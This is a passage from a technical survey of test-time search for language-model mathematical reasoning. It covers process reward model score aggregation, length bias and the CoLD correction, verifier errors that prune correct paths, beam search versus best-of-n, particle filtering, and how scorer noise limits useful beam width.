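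Earlier studies had favoured the minimum step score, but Snell and colleagues got better results from the last one. They suggest that the difference comes from their training labels, which were estimated success rates instead of right-or-wrong judgements. Using only the last score makes a process reward model (PRM) work much like an outcome reward model (ORM), but their PRM still outperformed an ORM trained on the same base model, and its lead grew with the number of samples. They suggest that training on individual steps may have taught the network useful features, even when the final selection ignores most of the step scores.

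*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares three of these rules on MATH-500, using two 7-billion-parameter PRMs. The table shows accuracy when the answer comes from the highest-scoring solution.

| Rule | Skywork PRM | Qwen2.5-Math PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 83.0% | 87.4% |
| Last score | 84.4% | 87.6% |
| Mean | 85.8% | 87.8% |

The choice of rule made a difference of 2.8 points for Skywork but only 0.4 for Qwen. Liu and colleagues think Qwen's cleaner training data explain this. Its developers had used a language model to remove wrong steps that were labeled as correct, so a step with a high score was more likely to be correct. The rule also mattered less with weighted voting. Skywork's accuracy was between 86.6% and 87.0% under the three rules, and Qwen's was 87.6% under all of them.

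### Changing the PRM at a fixed budget

The PRM can affect the length of solutions even if the model, budget and search method stay the same. Liu and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and PRMs with 1.5 to 72 billion, using budgets of 4 to 256. They found that searches with RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B consistently used more tokens than searches with RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B, nearly twice as many.

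Both PRMs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but one was trained on examples from a DeepSeek mathematics model and the other on examples from a fine-tuned Mistral model.

| Training data | Mistral | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per solution | 236.9 | 333.1 |
| Average tokens per step | 46.6 | 58.4 |

The DeepSeek solutions were 41% longer and their steps 25% longer. Liu and colleagues suggest that each PRM learned to prefer solutions of the length it had seen in training. Repeated selection could turn that preference into a larger difference in the output, as in the stopping example at the start of this section. But this compares only two PRMs, and their training solutions probably also differed in style and accuracy. A more direct test would vary the length of training examples from one source while keeping their content the same.

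On one problem, changing the PRM changed both the length of the search and its answer. The task was to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 that contains only the digits 0 and 2, which is 2220. With the Mistral PRM, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used 890 tokens and answered 660, which contains a forbidden digit. The PRM scored the step that introduced 660 at 0.87. With the DeepSeek PRM, the search used 2,419 tokens and found the right answer after trying several numbers.

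The longer solution tried 2200 before 2020 and 22000 before 2220, so it never properly established that 2220 was the smallest possibility. The PRM still scored every numbered step between 0.85 and 0.92. It gave both solutions 0.81 for their final statement, although only one was correct.

Longer output didn't always bring higher accuracy. Searches with a Qwen2.5-Math PRM used more tokens than searches with Skywork-PRM-7B, but their accuracy was very similar.

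Whether step-level search was worth using also depended on the PRM. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500, search with the Skywork and Qwen PRMs improved markedly as the budget grew, but search with Math-Shepherd or the RLHFlow PRMs did worse than majority voting. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to PRMs generalising poorly to solutions from models they didn't see in training. In *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the best way to weight PRM scores in a vote also differed between pairs of models and PRMs, and that low scores should often count against an answer.

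The best search method also depended on the model's size. Below 7 billion parameters, best-of-n worked better on easy problems and beam search on harder ones, much as Snell and colleagues had found. With 72 billion parameters, best-of-n worked best at every difficulty level, perhaps because the model could choose good steps without a search to guide it.

Liu and colleagues defined difficulty by fixed thresholds for the model's success rate instead of dividing the problems into equal groups. With equal groups, problems that a strong model almost always solves can be labelled moderately difficult, because they fill several of the groups. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, for example, had a success rate above 80% on 76.2% of the problems.

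Diverse verifier tree search, a variant of beam search, worked well on easy and medium problems for models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. It divides the compute budget among several separate beam searches and compares candidates only within each search, so one overrated opening can't displace all the others.

### Lengthening steps without adding content

In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether PRMs prefer longer steps. They lengthened each step of existing mathematical solutions, either by repeating it or by asking a DeepSeek model to rewrite it more wordily. They told the model to keep the same number of steps and preserve any mistakes. A manual check of 300 pairs found that 95.3% kept their original meaning. The PRM generally gave the longer steps higher scores.

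This kind of padding can raise a solution's score even under rules that discourage extra steps. Zheng and colleagues scored each solution by its weakest step. Adding a step can't raise that minimum, but making every existing step wordier can, if the PRM gives wordy steps higher scores. The rule for combining step scores therefore affects how many steps a selected solution has, and any PRM bias toward wordiness affects how long those steps are.

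Their method, also called CoLD, adds a second network, the bias estimator, which learns to predict the part of a score that comes from length and wordy style. It also subtracts a small penalty for every token. The adjusted score of a step is

adjusted score = g × (r − c) − α × ℓ

where r is the PRM's score, g is the bias estimator's output on a scale from 0 to 1, ℓ is the number of tokens in the step, and c and α are constants. A value of 1.1 for c generally worked well. Since r is never above 1, the term in brackets is then negative, and a larger g lowers the adjusted score.

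For example, suppose that a 50-token step has r = 0.90 and g = 0.30, while a padded 100-token version has r = 0.93 and g = 0.40. The padded version has the higher PRM score, but with c = 1.1 and α = 0.0001, the adjusted scores are −0.065 for the short version and −0.078 for the padded one. The effect of g depends on c. For one smaller model, the best value of c was 0.7, and a larger g then raises the adjusted score of any step with r above 0.7.

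In the full method, Zheng and colleagues train the PRM and the bias estimator together. The training discourages the PRM's scores from correlating with step length and encourages the estimator's output to do so. To stop the estimator from learning whether the mathematics is right, they randomly replace the tokens it reads with others that have nearby numbers in the vocabulary, which obscures the content but preserves the length. Without these replacements, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 49.2% to 47.2%.

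They tested the method on MATH-500 and GSM-Plus, a set of modified grade-school problems. For each problem, the PRM chose one of 16 solutions based on the output of Llama-3-70B-Instruct. These are the averages across the two sets:

| Scoring method | Accuracy | Tokens in selected solution |
|---|---|---|
| PRM alone | 57.9% | 440 |
| PRM with length penalty | 58.2% | 398 |
| PRM with bias estimator | 58.2% | 414 |
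| PRM with both | 60.1% | 315 |
| Joint training, without length penalty | 60.7% | 366 |
| Full CoLD | 61.5% | 258 |

A plain length penalty shortened the selected solutions by about 10% but barely changed accuracy. It penalizes a necessary calculation as much as a redundant remark of the same length. The full method shortened the solutions by 41% and raised accuracy by 3.6 points.

The reduction in length is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use. Eight of the 16 candidates were original solutions, and the other eight were deliberately lengthened versions. The PRM could therefore select padded text more often than among ordinary samples, which made the starting figure of 440 tokens unusually high.

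The gain in accuracy is harder to explain this way. A lengthened copy normally has the same answer as the original, so choosing the original instead would save tokens without correcting the answer. Most of the gain must have come from choosing different underlying solutions. Some of it may reflect a better PRM overall, since the joint training also changed how the PRM judged correctness. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, the CoLD PRM averaged 60.9, compared with 56.5 for another PRM of the same size trained on the same human labels.

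Accuracy rose by only 1.1 points for two smaller models, MetaMath-Mistral-7B and MuggleMath-13B, although the selected solutions were 31% and 21% shorter. It rose more for two newer and stronger models on MATH-500, from 85.2% to 90.4% for Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct and from 89.6% to 91.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The selected solutions were about 30% shorter for both.

Too strong a penalty replaces one length bias with another. When Zheng and colleagues raised α from 0.0001 to 0.1, the solutions selected for Llama-3-70B-Instruct shrank from 258 to 200 tokens, and accuracy fell from 61.5% to 53.7%. At α = 0.1, a 50-token step loses 5 points, far more than the PRM's score can vary. Since a solution's score is that of its lowest-scoring step, the selection mostly returns the solution whose longest step is shortest, whether or not it is correct.

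Zheng and colleagues selected among finished solutions, so their results don't show how CoLD would affect a step-by-step search. Correcting a preference for wordy steps could matter more there, because the preference would influence every round. The correction would not necessarily prevent repeated endings, since redundant remarks such as "And we're done!" are already short.

### Scorers that are too strict or too generous

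Some scorers may have the opposite effect. In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to judge 594,690 steps from Lightman and colleagues' human-labelled data. In a held-out sample, the share of steps it accepted was 7.8 percentage points lower than the share human labellers marked as correct. The shortfall was 14.6 points for calculations and 11.9 for steps that checked earlier work, and it grew towards the end of a solution.

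A search guided by such a judge would probably favour solutions with less explicit calculation, less checking and fewer steps. Suppose the judge has an independent 8% chance of wrongly rejecting each correct step. A correct three-step solution would then pass every check 78% of the time, compared with 51% for a correct eight-step solution.

Murugaboopathy and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how it had erred and asked it to grade again. The message described how far its scores fell short overall, which types of step it underrated and how its error changed towards the end of a solution. This reduced the shortfall from 7.8 to 0.9 points and halved the number of correct steps it rejected. A message that gave only the overall shortfall worked about as well. They conclude that the feedback made the model less strict but no better at telling correct steps from wrong ones. Such feedback could reduce a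 bias against long solutions, but it would not help a model that lacks the mathematical skill to judge them.

Many PRMs have the opposite fault and approve too many wrong steps. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that a widely used 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM correctly labelled 95% of correct steps but only 31% of wrong ones. They trace this partly to the training data. In Lightman and colleagues' data, 73.1% of the steps are correct, but only 14.2% of the solutions are correct throughout. A PRM that learns to label each step separately can do well on such data by approving most steps.

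A geometry problem from Liu and colleagues shows how highly a PRM can score a mistake. In a right-angled triangle, the solution confused the hypotenuse with one of the shorter sides and gave that side's length as 10 instead of √51. The PRM scored the mistaken equation at 0.90 and the final answer at 0.99. Scores this high would not lead a search to abandon the path, and more steps built on the same mistake may also score well.

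Agrawal and colleagues propose a training method, PRISM, that teaches a PRM to rank alternative next steps instead of labelling each step separately. To get more examples of bad next steps, they take a later step from the same solution and present it too early. For instance, the final root of a quadratic equation may be correct, but it is a bad next step before the intermediate work. This training could discourage search from jumping to an answer in one or two steps, although it could also penalise legitimate shortcuts.

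On PRMBench, a test of step-level judgement, PRISM reduced the share of wrong steps that the PRM accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%. At that rate, a high score was still weak evidence that a step was right. Agrawal and colleagues also report accuracy improvements of up to 22% for step-level search and up to 33% for best-of-n.

They also prove that accepting wrong solutions limits best-of-n however many samples it draws. Suppose that a fraction p of the model's solutions is correct, and that a pass-or-fail scorer accepts every correct solution and a fraction f of the wrong ones. With enough samples, the chance that the selected solution is correct approaches

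p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If p is 0.3 and f is 0.2, the limit is 68%. Drawing more samples produces more correct solutions, but also more wrong solutions that pass.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that rejecting correct solutions is less serious because it only slows the search, but their proof assumes a scorer that never accepts a wrong solution. If a scorer makes both kinds of error, rejecting correct solutions also lowers the limit. In the same example, rejecting 30% of correct solutions lowers the limit from 68% to 60%, because a smaller share of the solutions that pass are correct.

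## Verifiers that discard every path to the right answer

Step-level search saves computation by abandoning partial solutions that a verifier scores badly. If it abandons every partial solution that could have led to the right answer, it fails, however many other solutions it finishes. Repeated sampling can't fail this way because it completes every solution. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared the two methods in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* and found that search does better with few solutions but falls behind repeated sampling as the number grows.

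### Search against repeated sampling

The experiments used two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, fine-tuned on problems from GSM8K or MATH. Beam search kept b partial solutions after each step and sampled eight continuations of each, so with b = 32 it chose among 256 candidates in every round. The experiments then compared the coverage of the b finished solutions with that of b independent samples from the same model.

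The experiments used two kinds of verifier. The first was a value model, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer. It was trained on 50 solutions per GSM8K problem and 100 per MATH problem, labelled by their final answers. The second was a process reward model (PRM) trained on Math-Shepherd, a public dataset of step labels.

With one solution per problem, search was far ahead of independent sampling. On GSM8K, PRM-guided search covered over 20 percentage points more of the problems. With 16 solutions per problem, it was behind, and with 32 it trailed by about 5 points. Search lost by more on MATH, by about 20 points with the value model and nearly 30 with the PRM.

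The table shows search's lead over repeated sampling with DeepSeekMath, in percentage points of coverage. MATH problems range from level 1 (easiest) to level 5. For the last two rows, Yu, Li and Wang left the tested level out of the training data.

| MATH problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
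| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search therefore lost most on hard problems, where concentrating effort on promising paths should help most. The losses were larger on unfamiliar problems, though only slightly for the PRM. The PRM's poor results may be partly due to its training data, Math-Shepherd, in which Yu, Li and Wang noticed some unlabeled steps.

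### Selection failures and generation failures

A search can fail because the language model never writes a good next step, or because the verifier discards the good ones. To separate these causes, Yu, Li and Wang examined searches in which the value model kept 8 of 64 candidates per round. They had the language model complete each candidate 4 times for GSM8K and 16 times for MATH, and called a candidate valid if any completion reached the right answer.

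A failed search counted as a generation failure if the model produced no valid candidate at some step, and as a selection failure if valid candidates existed but the search kept none of them. Selection failures made up 77% to 89% of the total, depending on the model and the problems. Most selection failures happened when only a small fraction of the candidates were valid.

They also looked at the first round alone, with up to 256 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, more problems had at least one valid opening, but the verifiers barely improved at keeping one, and sometimes got worse.

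The 77% to 89% range probably overstates how much a better verifier could fix. If all 64 candidates are equally poor and each completion has a 1% chance of reaching the right answer, then with 16 completions per candidate, about nine or ten candidates will count as valid by luck. A search that keeps eight candidates at random has a 28% chance of keeping none of these. That would count as a selection failure, even though no candidate was better than any other.

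### Coverage and computing cost

Coverage overstates how well repeated sampling works, because it counts a problem as solved if any sample is correct, while in practice one answer still has to be chosen. A proof checker or a good test suite can make that choice, but ordinary mathematics problems have no such check. Brown and colleagues found that coverage can far exceed the accuracy of the chosen answer.

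Suppose repeated sampling finds a correct solution for 90% of problems and search for only 70% (these figures are invented). If search leaves fewer wrong solutions to choose from, a scorer might pick a correct one 80% of the time when one exists, compared with 60% for repeated sampling. Search would then answer 56% of the problems correctly and repeated sampling 54%. However, measuring coverage doesn't fully explain the reversal, since Snell and colleagues measured the accuracy of final answers and also saw beam search lose its lead at large budgets.

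Comparing beam search with repeated sampling at the same number of finished solutions favours beam search, because it uses more computation per solution. It generates eight candidates for every step it keeps, so it produces about eight times as much text, and it also has to run the verifier.

A follow-up paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025), gives figures that allow a rough correction. On GSM8K with Mistral, a single solution from value-guided search was correct on 75.4% of problems, compared with 52.9% for one independent sample. But eight independent samples, which take about as much generation as the single searched solution, included at least one correct answer on 84.7%. Search was therefore already behind on this measure with one solution, though it delivered a single answer, while the eight samples still needed a scorer or a vote to choose one.

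*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) avoids the problem with coverage by comparing the accuracy of final answers. None of its tree searches beat best-of-n, although they used more compute. The methods that relied most on the PRM's scores for unfinished solutions did significantly worse than best-of-n. Those scores became less reliable deeper into a solution, but scores for finished solutions were the most reliable.

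### Losing a path for good

Even a verifier that rarely makes mistakes can ruin a long search. Suppose that it has a 97% chance of keeping at least one valid path at each step, independently of the other steps. After 10 steps, a valid path survives 74% of the time. After 40 steps, the figure is

0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30

To have a 90% chance of keeping at least one path to the right answer over 40 steps, the verifier would have to keep one 99.7% of the time at each step. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so the exact figures will differ, but a search that only moves forward cannot recover a path it has dropped.

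A search can lose a valid path even when the verifier gives it a high score. Beam search keeps a fixed number of candidates, so it drops a valid step that scores 0.8 if enough wrong steps score 0.9. Agrawal and colleagues' PRISM paper documented PRMs that approve wrong steps, and this fault can therefore also cause a search to discard right ones.

PRISM training made a Qwen PRM accept fewer wrong steps, but it also raised the share of correct steps the PRM rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%. Agrawal and colleagues argue that such rejections only slow the search. This applies to best-of-n, where another correct solution can replace a rejected one, but not to a search that prunes. If a search dropped every rejected step, a correct ten-step path would survive 64% of the time under the original PRM and 26% under the PRISM version.

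PRISM still improved beam search, probably because both the search and the training compare steps with each other. A correct step with a low score stays in the beam as long as the competing steps score even lower. Results on ProcessBench were mixed. The combined score for recognising wrong and correct solutions rose from 81.8 to 82.4 on GSM8K problems but fell from 66.7 to 64.8 on olympiad problems.

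### When beam search beats best-of-n on long problems

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves conditions under which beam search keeps the right answer. Its version of beam search uses a verifier only at the end, when a reward model chooses among the finished solutions. Until then, it samples N next tokens for each partial solution, estimates each token's probability from how often it appears, and keeps the b partial solutions with the highest estimated probability.

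He and colleagues constructed a model that gives the right token a probability of 1/C at each position. With this model, ordinary beam search loses the right answer at least half the time if N is no more than C²/16, for any b from 2 to N/2.

With C = 100 and N = 500, for example, the right first token appears about five times, so its estimated probability is 0.01. There are so many possible wrong tokens that each one sampled appears only once, which gives it an estimate of 0.002, far above its true probability. In the constructed model, each wrong token has two equally likely continuations, so every wrong pair of tokens scores about 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001. The right pair scores 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Hundreds of wrong pairs outrank it, so even a beam of 250 drops it.

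The construction requires C to be at least 50 and the vocabulary to be much larger than C⁴, or well over 6 million tokens. No ordinary language model has a vocabulary that large, so the proof shows that this failure is possible but not how common it is.

The proposed remedy, confidence-filtered beam search, drops any next token whose estimated probability falls below a threshold before it ranks the partial solutions. In the theory, the threshold is slightly below the right token's true probability. In the example, a threshold of 0.009 would remove every token that appeared only once. With this filter, the number of samples that guarantees success grows roughly in proportion to C instead of C², if the solution's length and the other conditions stay the same.

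The constants in the proof are large, so even in the best case, the guaranteed number for the filtered search falls below C²/16 only when the right token's probability is less than about 1 in 7,400. The ideal threshold also depends on a probability that nobody knows in advance, so the practical version uses 30% of the frequency of the most common next token as its threshold.

The guarantee needs a further condition, which He and colleagues call prefix competitiveness. At every length t, the beginning of the right solution must be more probable than any other text of t tokens, by a factor of at least

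e^(κ × t)

where κ is a positive constant. With κ = 0.1, the right beginning must be at least 2.7 times as probable as any rival after 10 tokens and 55 times after 40. If this condition fails, more samples may not help. He and colleagues give an example in which a beam of width one loses the right answer at least three quarters of the time, whatever the value of N.

This condition is demanding because it implies that the right solution is the model's most probable text at every length. Fixing the length rules out the empty outputs that exact search found, but a correct solution can still begin with an unusual step. If several correct solutions exist, one must be more probable than all the others. With a beam of width b, the guarantee can hold with up to b − 1 rivals that break the rule at each length, though it weakens as their number rises.

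When the condition holds, beam search has a large advantage on long problems. Best-of-n has to sample the whole correct solution in one attempt. If each correct token has a probability of 0.8, a 40-token solution appears about once in 7,500 samples, and the number of samples needed grows exponentially with length. Beam search only has to find the correct token at each position and rank the resulting text highly enough. The amount of sampling it needs grows at most with the cube of the length, apart from logarithmic factors.

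Beam search's errors also build up over 40 steps, but in this theory they come from chance in the sampling, so a larger N makes them rarer. Raising the success rate at each step from 97% to 99.9% would raise the chance that a correct path survives all 40 steps from 30% to 96%. The value model's errors in the experiments on GSM8K and MATH came instead from how it scored the steps. If a verifier consistently scores a wrong kind of step above correct ones, sampling more candidates gives it more of those wrong steps to select.

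Under this theory, choosing among the finished solutions is still a problem. The bound on the total loss includes a term for the reward model's errors. This term doesn't shrink with more samples and can grow exponentially with length. For the 40-token example with a mean squared reward error of 0.01, it is about 17, while the worst possible loss is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. A variant that returns the most probable finished solution avoids this term, but it requires the condition to hold without exception.

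He et al. tested the practical version with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 500 problems in multiplying 4 × 4 matrices. With similar numbers of sampled tokens, the filtered search solved 38.8%, ordinary beam search 37.2% and best-of-n 33.2%. The gap between the two beam searches is eight problems, which could easily be chance. Widening the beam from two to eight and lowering the threshold raised the filtered search's accuracy to 55.0%, but required more sampled tokens. Matrix multiplication follows a fixed procedure, so the right working is more likely to be the most probable text than it would be for an open-ended proof.

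### Relying less on the verifier

A simple way to protect valid paths is to choose candidates partly at random. Yu, Li and Wang sampled them with probabilities proportional to e^(score/T), where a higher temperature T gives the scores less influence. Among rounds with at least one valid path, they measured how often selection kept one. At T = 10, that rate rose by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on the unfamiliar level 5 problems.

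The value model's scores lie roughly between 0 and 1, so at T = 10 the best candidate is only about 1.1 times as likely to be kept as the worst. Nearly ignoring the verifier therefore preserved valid paths better than following its ranking, possibly because the top-ranked candidates resemble each other and tend to be wrong together. These tests covered single rounds, and choosing almost at random throughout a search would lose most of the verifier's benefit.

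They also tried completing each candidate once and having the same verifier score the finished solution. This worked best when they ignored the partial solution's original score, with gains of 1.7 to 6.0 points. It takes a lot of compute, though, because the model has to finish every candidate in every round.

A follow-up paper replaced the value model's single score with a range of plausible scores. The range is wider for partial solutions unlike those in the training data. The search draws one score from each candidate's range and keeps the candidate with the highest draw, then repeats this until it has enough different candidates. A candidate with a middling but uncertain score therefore sometimes survives.

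With 16 solutions per problem on GSM8K, the method raised coverage from 85.8% to 90.5%, about the same as repeated sampling (90.8%). With one solution, it lowered coverage from 75.4% to 67.8%, so the added randomness hurts when the search can keep only one path. Yu, Li and Wang report that the method was ineffective on MATH, where the value model was too weak for knowing its uncertainty to help.

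*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also estimates a PRM's uncertainty, by running it repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off. A trained controller then allocates additional computation. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) instead proposes choosing steps that still look good under the worst plausible errors in the PRM's scores. This method needs no further training and improved PRM-guided search by 17% to 35% on average.

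After each step, particle filtering randomly draws a new set of partial solutions from the current ones, with replacement, favoring those with higher scores. Suppose that three wrong partial solutions score 0.9 and a valid one scores 0.6. Beam search with a width of two always drops the valid one. If particle filtering draws four replacements with probabilities proportional to e^score, it keeps the valid one 59% of the time.

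Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs*, tested this method on MATH-500 with a budget of 64 solutions. They measured the accuracy of final answers, which avoids the problem with coverage. They estimate that the method generates about as much text as 64 independent solutions if the system reuses its work on shared beginnings.

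| Model | Weighted best-of-n | Diverse verifier tree search | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 47.8% | 52.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.0% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 84.6% | 85.4% | 87.0% |

Particle filtering can still lose valid paths. If a few partial solutions score much higher than the rest early on, their copies soon fill the set, and the search becomes nearly greedy. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) describes a version that looks one step ahead and flattens the probabilities when variety falls. This version outperformed ordinary particle filtering on a 2025 mathematics competition at every compute budget tested.

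A search can also undo its mistakes. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) proposes VGB, a method that can delete the latest step as well as add a new one. VGB adds a particular step with probability proportional to the model's probability for that step times the verifier's score for the solution with that step added. It deletes the latest step with probability proportional to the verifier's score for the current partial solution.

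If the verifier's scores are accurate, the average score of the next steps, weighted by their probabilities, equals the current score, so the search is equally likely to go forward or back. Suppose the verifier overrates a bad step, scoring it 0.9, and the possible next steps average only 0.2. The search then goes back with a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. The verifier's later scores can therefore correct its earlier mistake, which is especially useful if it tends to recognise errors one step late.

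Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, with VGB, small errors in the scores of partial solutions do not build up as the output gets longer, as long as every score is within a fixed factor of the true value and finished outputs can be checked exactly. However, VGB takes extra steps, and the number needed to produce a finished output grows with the square or cube of its length. They tested VGB on small tasks, such as completing sequences of matching brackets and writing test cases for a Python function, but not on long mathematical solutions. On the bracket task, no setting of the ordinary block-by-block searches beat VGB on both accuracy and variety with a similar number of calls to the model.

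## Noisy scores and the useful width of a beam

A wider beam gives a valid path more chances to survive but also increases the number of wrong paths the scorer might overrate. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula for the width at which the harm outweighs the benefit, based only on how well the scorer separates right candidates from wrong ones.

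### Why the best wrong candidate looks better than it is

Suppose a candidate's score is its true quality plus a normally distributed random error with standard deviation s, the scorer's noise. One of the n candidates in the pool is right, and its true quality is higher than the others' by D, the quality gap.

A scorer is as likely to overrate a single wrong candidate as to underrate it, so the errors average out to zero. But the highest-scoring of several wrong candidates is usually overrated. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best of three wrong candidates scores 0.85 above its true quality on average, and the best of 15 scores 1.74 above. The right candidate is a single draw, so its score has no such upward bias.

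The size of the bonus follows from how quickly large errors become rare. The chance that one error exceeds t shrinks roughly like e^(−t²/2s²). Among n − 1 wrong candidates, about (n − 1) × e^(−t²/2s²) should therefore exceed t, and this number drops to one when

t = s × √(2 log(n − 1))

This is roughly the bonus of the best wrong candidate. Setting it equal to D and solving for n gives the limit on the candidate pool:

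n = 1 + exp(D² / (2s²))

In Dalal and colleagues' version of beam search, each of the k partial solutions gets k continuations, so the pool has k² candidates. The largest useful width is therefore the square root of the limit on pool size, rounded down.

| D/s | Limit on the pool | Largest useful width | Pool at which the averages actually cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 | 28 |
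| 2.33 | 16.1 | 4 | about 62 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 | about 440 |

The limit is very sensitive to noise. Doubling the noise of a scorer with a ratio of 3 cuts the useful width from 9 to 2. The last column uses the exact average of the highest error. The formula uses an approximation that is too high for pools of this size, so it underestimates the useful width even when its assumptions hold.

Dalal and colleagues give two further reasons for treating it as a lower bound. Beam search drops the right candidate only if at least k wrong ones outscore it, and real pools often contain several right candidates. They also prove a loose upper bound on the chance that a wrong candidate scores highest. For a ratio of 3 and a pool of 16, the bound is 57%, while the actual chance is about 13%.

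### Perplexity and a PRM as guides

Dalal and colleagues ran step-level beam search on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at beam widths of 1 to 4. At a width of 1, the model samples each step once, with no selection.

They compared two scorers. The first, perplexity, measures how surprising a text is to the model. It is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token, so the text with the lowest perplexity is also the one with the highest length-normalised probability. Perplexity needs no extra training, so it would be an easy way to guide the search if it worked. The second scorer was a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd, and the search used only its score for the latest step.

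| Model | Scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 71.3% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PRM | 71.7% | 73.8% | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 59.7% | 58.4% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PRM | 59.2% | 63.4% | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 42.4% | 42.0% | 41.0% | 38.5% |
| Mistral-7B | PRM | 42.3% | 50.8% | 47.9% | 51.2% |

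Search guided by perplexity did not improve Qwen's accuracy and lowered that of the other two models by up to 5.4 points, while search guided by the PRM raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points. The choice of scorer clearly mattered, but the losses are less certain than they appear in the table. Llama's accuracy at a width of 4 has a standard error of 3.4 points, so a fall of 5.4 points could be due to chance. These errors include differences between subjects, and a question-by-question comparison might show whether the losses are real.

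Dalal and colleagues conclude that the useful width is 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the PRM. They inferred these limits from accuracy and never measured D or s. The results fit the formula, but they would also fit almost any account in which the PRM is the better scorer. They did not test the PRM beyond a width of 4, where one subject with one random seed took about a week on a single GPU, so they never reached a width at which PRM-guided search stops helping.

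Mistral's accuracy on high-school biology questions was 63.0% without selection and 59.7% at a width of 4. In one selection, a path with the wrong answer scored 0.009 points higher than a path with the right one. Of 2,770 selections in this subject, 44.3% had a gap of less than 0.1 between the top two candidates. Small gaps may mean that the scorer can't separate good candidates from bad ones, but they also occur when the candidates are nearly identical, in which case the choice hardly matters.

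In 25 cases where the unselected answer was right and the searched answer was wrong, the wrong answer consistently had lower perplexity. Dalal and colleagues see this as evidence for their theory. But search selects for low perplexity, so its answers would tend to have lower perplexity even if perplexity had no relation to quality.

### Random error inflates the score without lowering quality

The formula assumes that a pool of any size contains exactly one right candidate. Every added candidate is therefore wrong, so the right one wins less often as the pool grows. With D/s = 1, it wins 55% of the time in a pool of 4 and 26% in a pool of 16. Picking at random would succeed only 25% and 6% of the time, so selecting by score still helps in a pool six times larger than the formula's limit.

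When a model draws candidates independently, the number of right ones grows with the pool. Let p be the share of right candidates. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a candidate with score r is right are

p/(1 − p) × exp(D × (r − m) / s²)

where m is the midpoint between the two true qualities. These odds always rise with the score. Since the draws are independent, winning the comparison reveals nothing about a candidate beyond its score. A larger pool raises the winning score, so it also raises the chance that the winner is right.

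The next table shows this for D = 1, s = 1 and p = 0.3, with a quality of 0 for wrong candidates and 1 for right ones.

| Candidates | Average score of the winner | Chance that the winner is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 30% |
| 4 | 1.44 | 52% |
| 16 | 2.27 | 70% |
| 100 | 3.09 | 84% |

The winner's true average quality equals the chance in the last column. With 100 candidates, the score overstates this quality by 2.25 points, but the winner is still far better than a random candidate, even though the formula implies that search should have stopped helping at two candidates.

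Overestimation and bad selection are therefore different problems. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, separates estimating the winning option's value from identifying the best option. It credits Smith and Winkler (2006) with the name "optimizer's curse" for the overestimation. Dalal and colleagues suggest subtracting the expected bonus from the highest score, but when the noise is equal for all candidates, the same correction applies to each and leaves their order unchanged. The correction would make the reported score more accurate without improving the choice.

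Gao and colleagues used the same argument to rule out such noise as the sole cause of over-optimisation in best-of-n. If quality and noise are both normal and independent, the expected quality of a response rises with its score by a fixed fraction:

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of any rise in the score is real.

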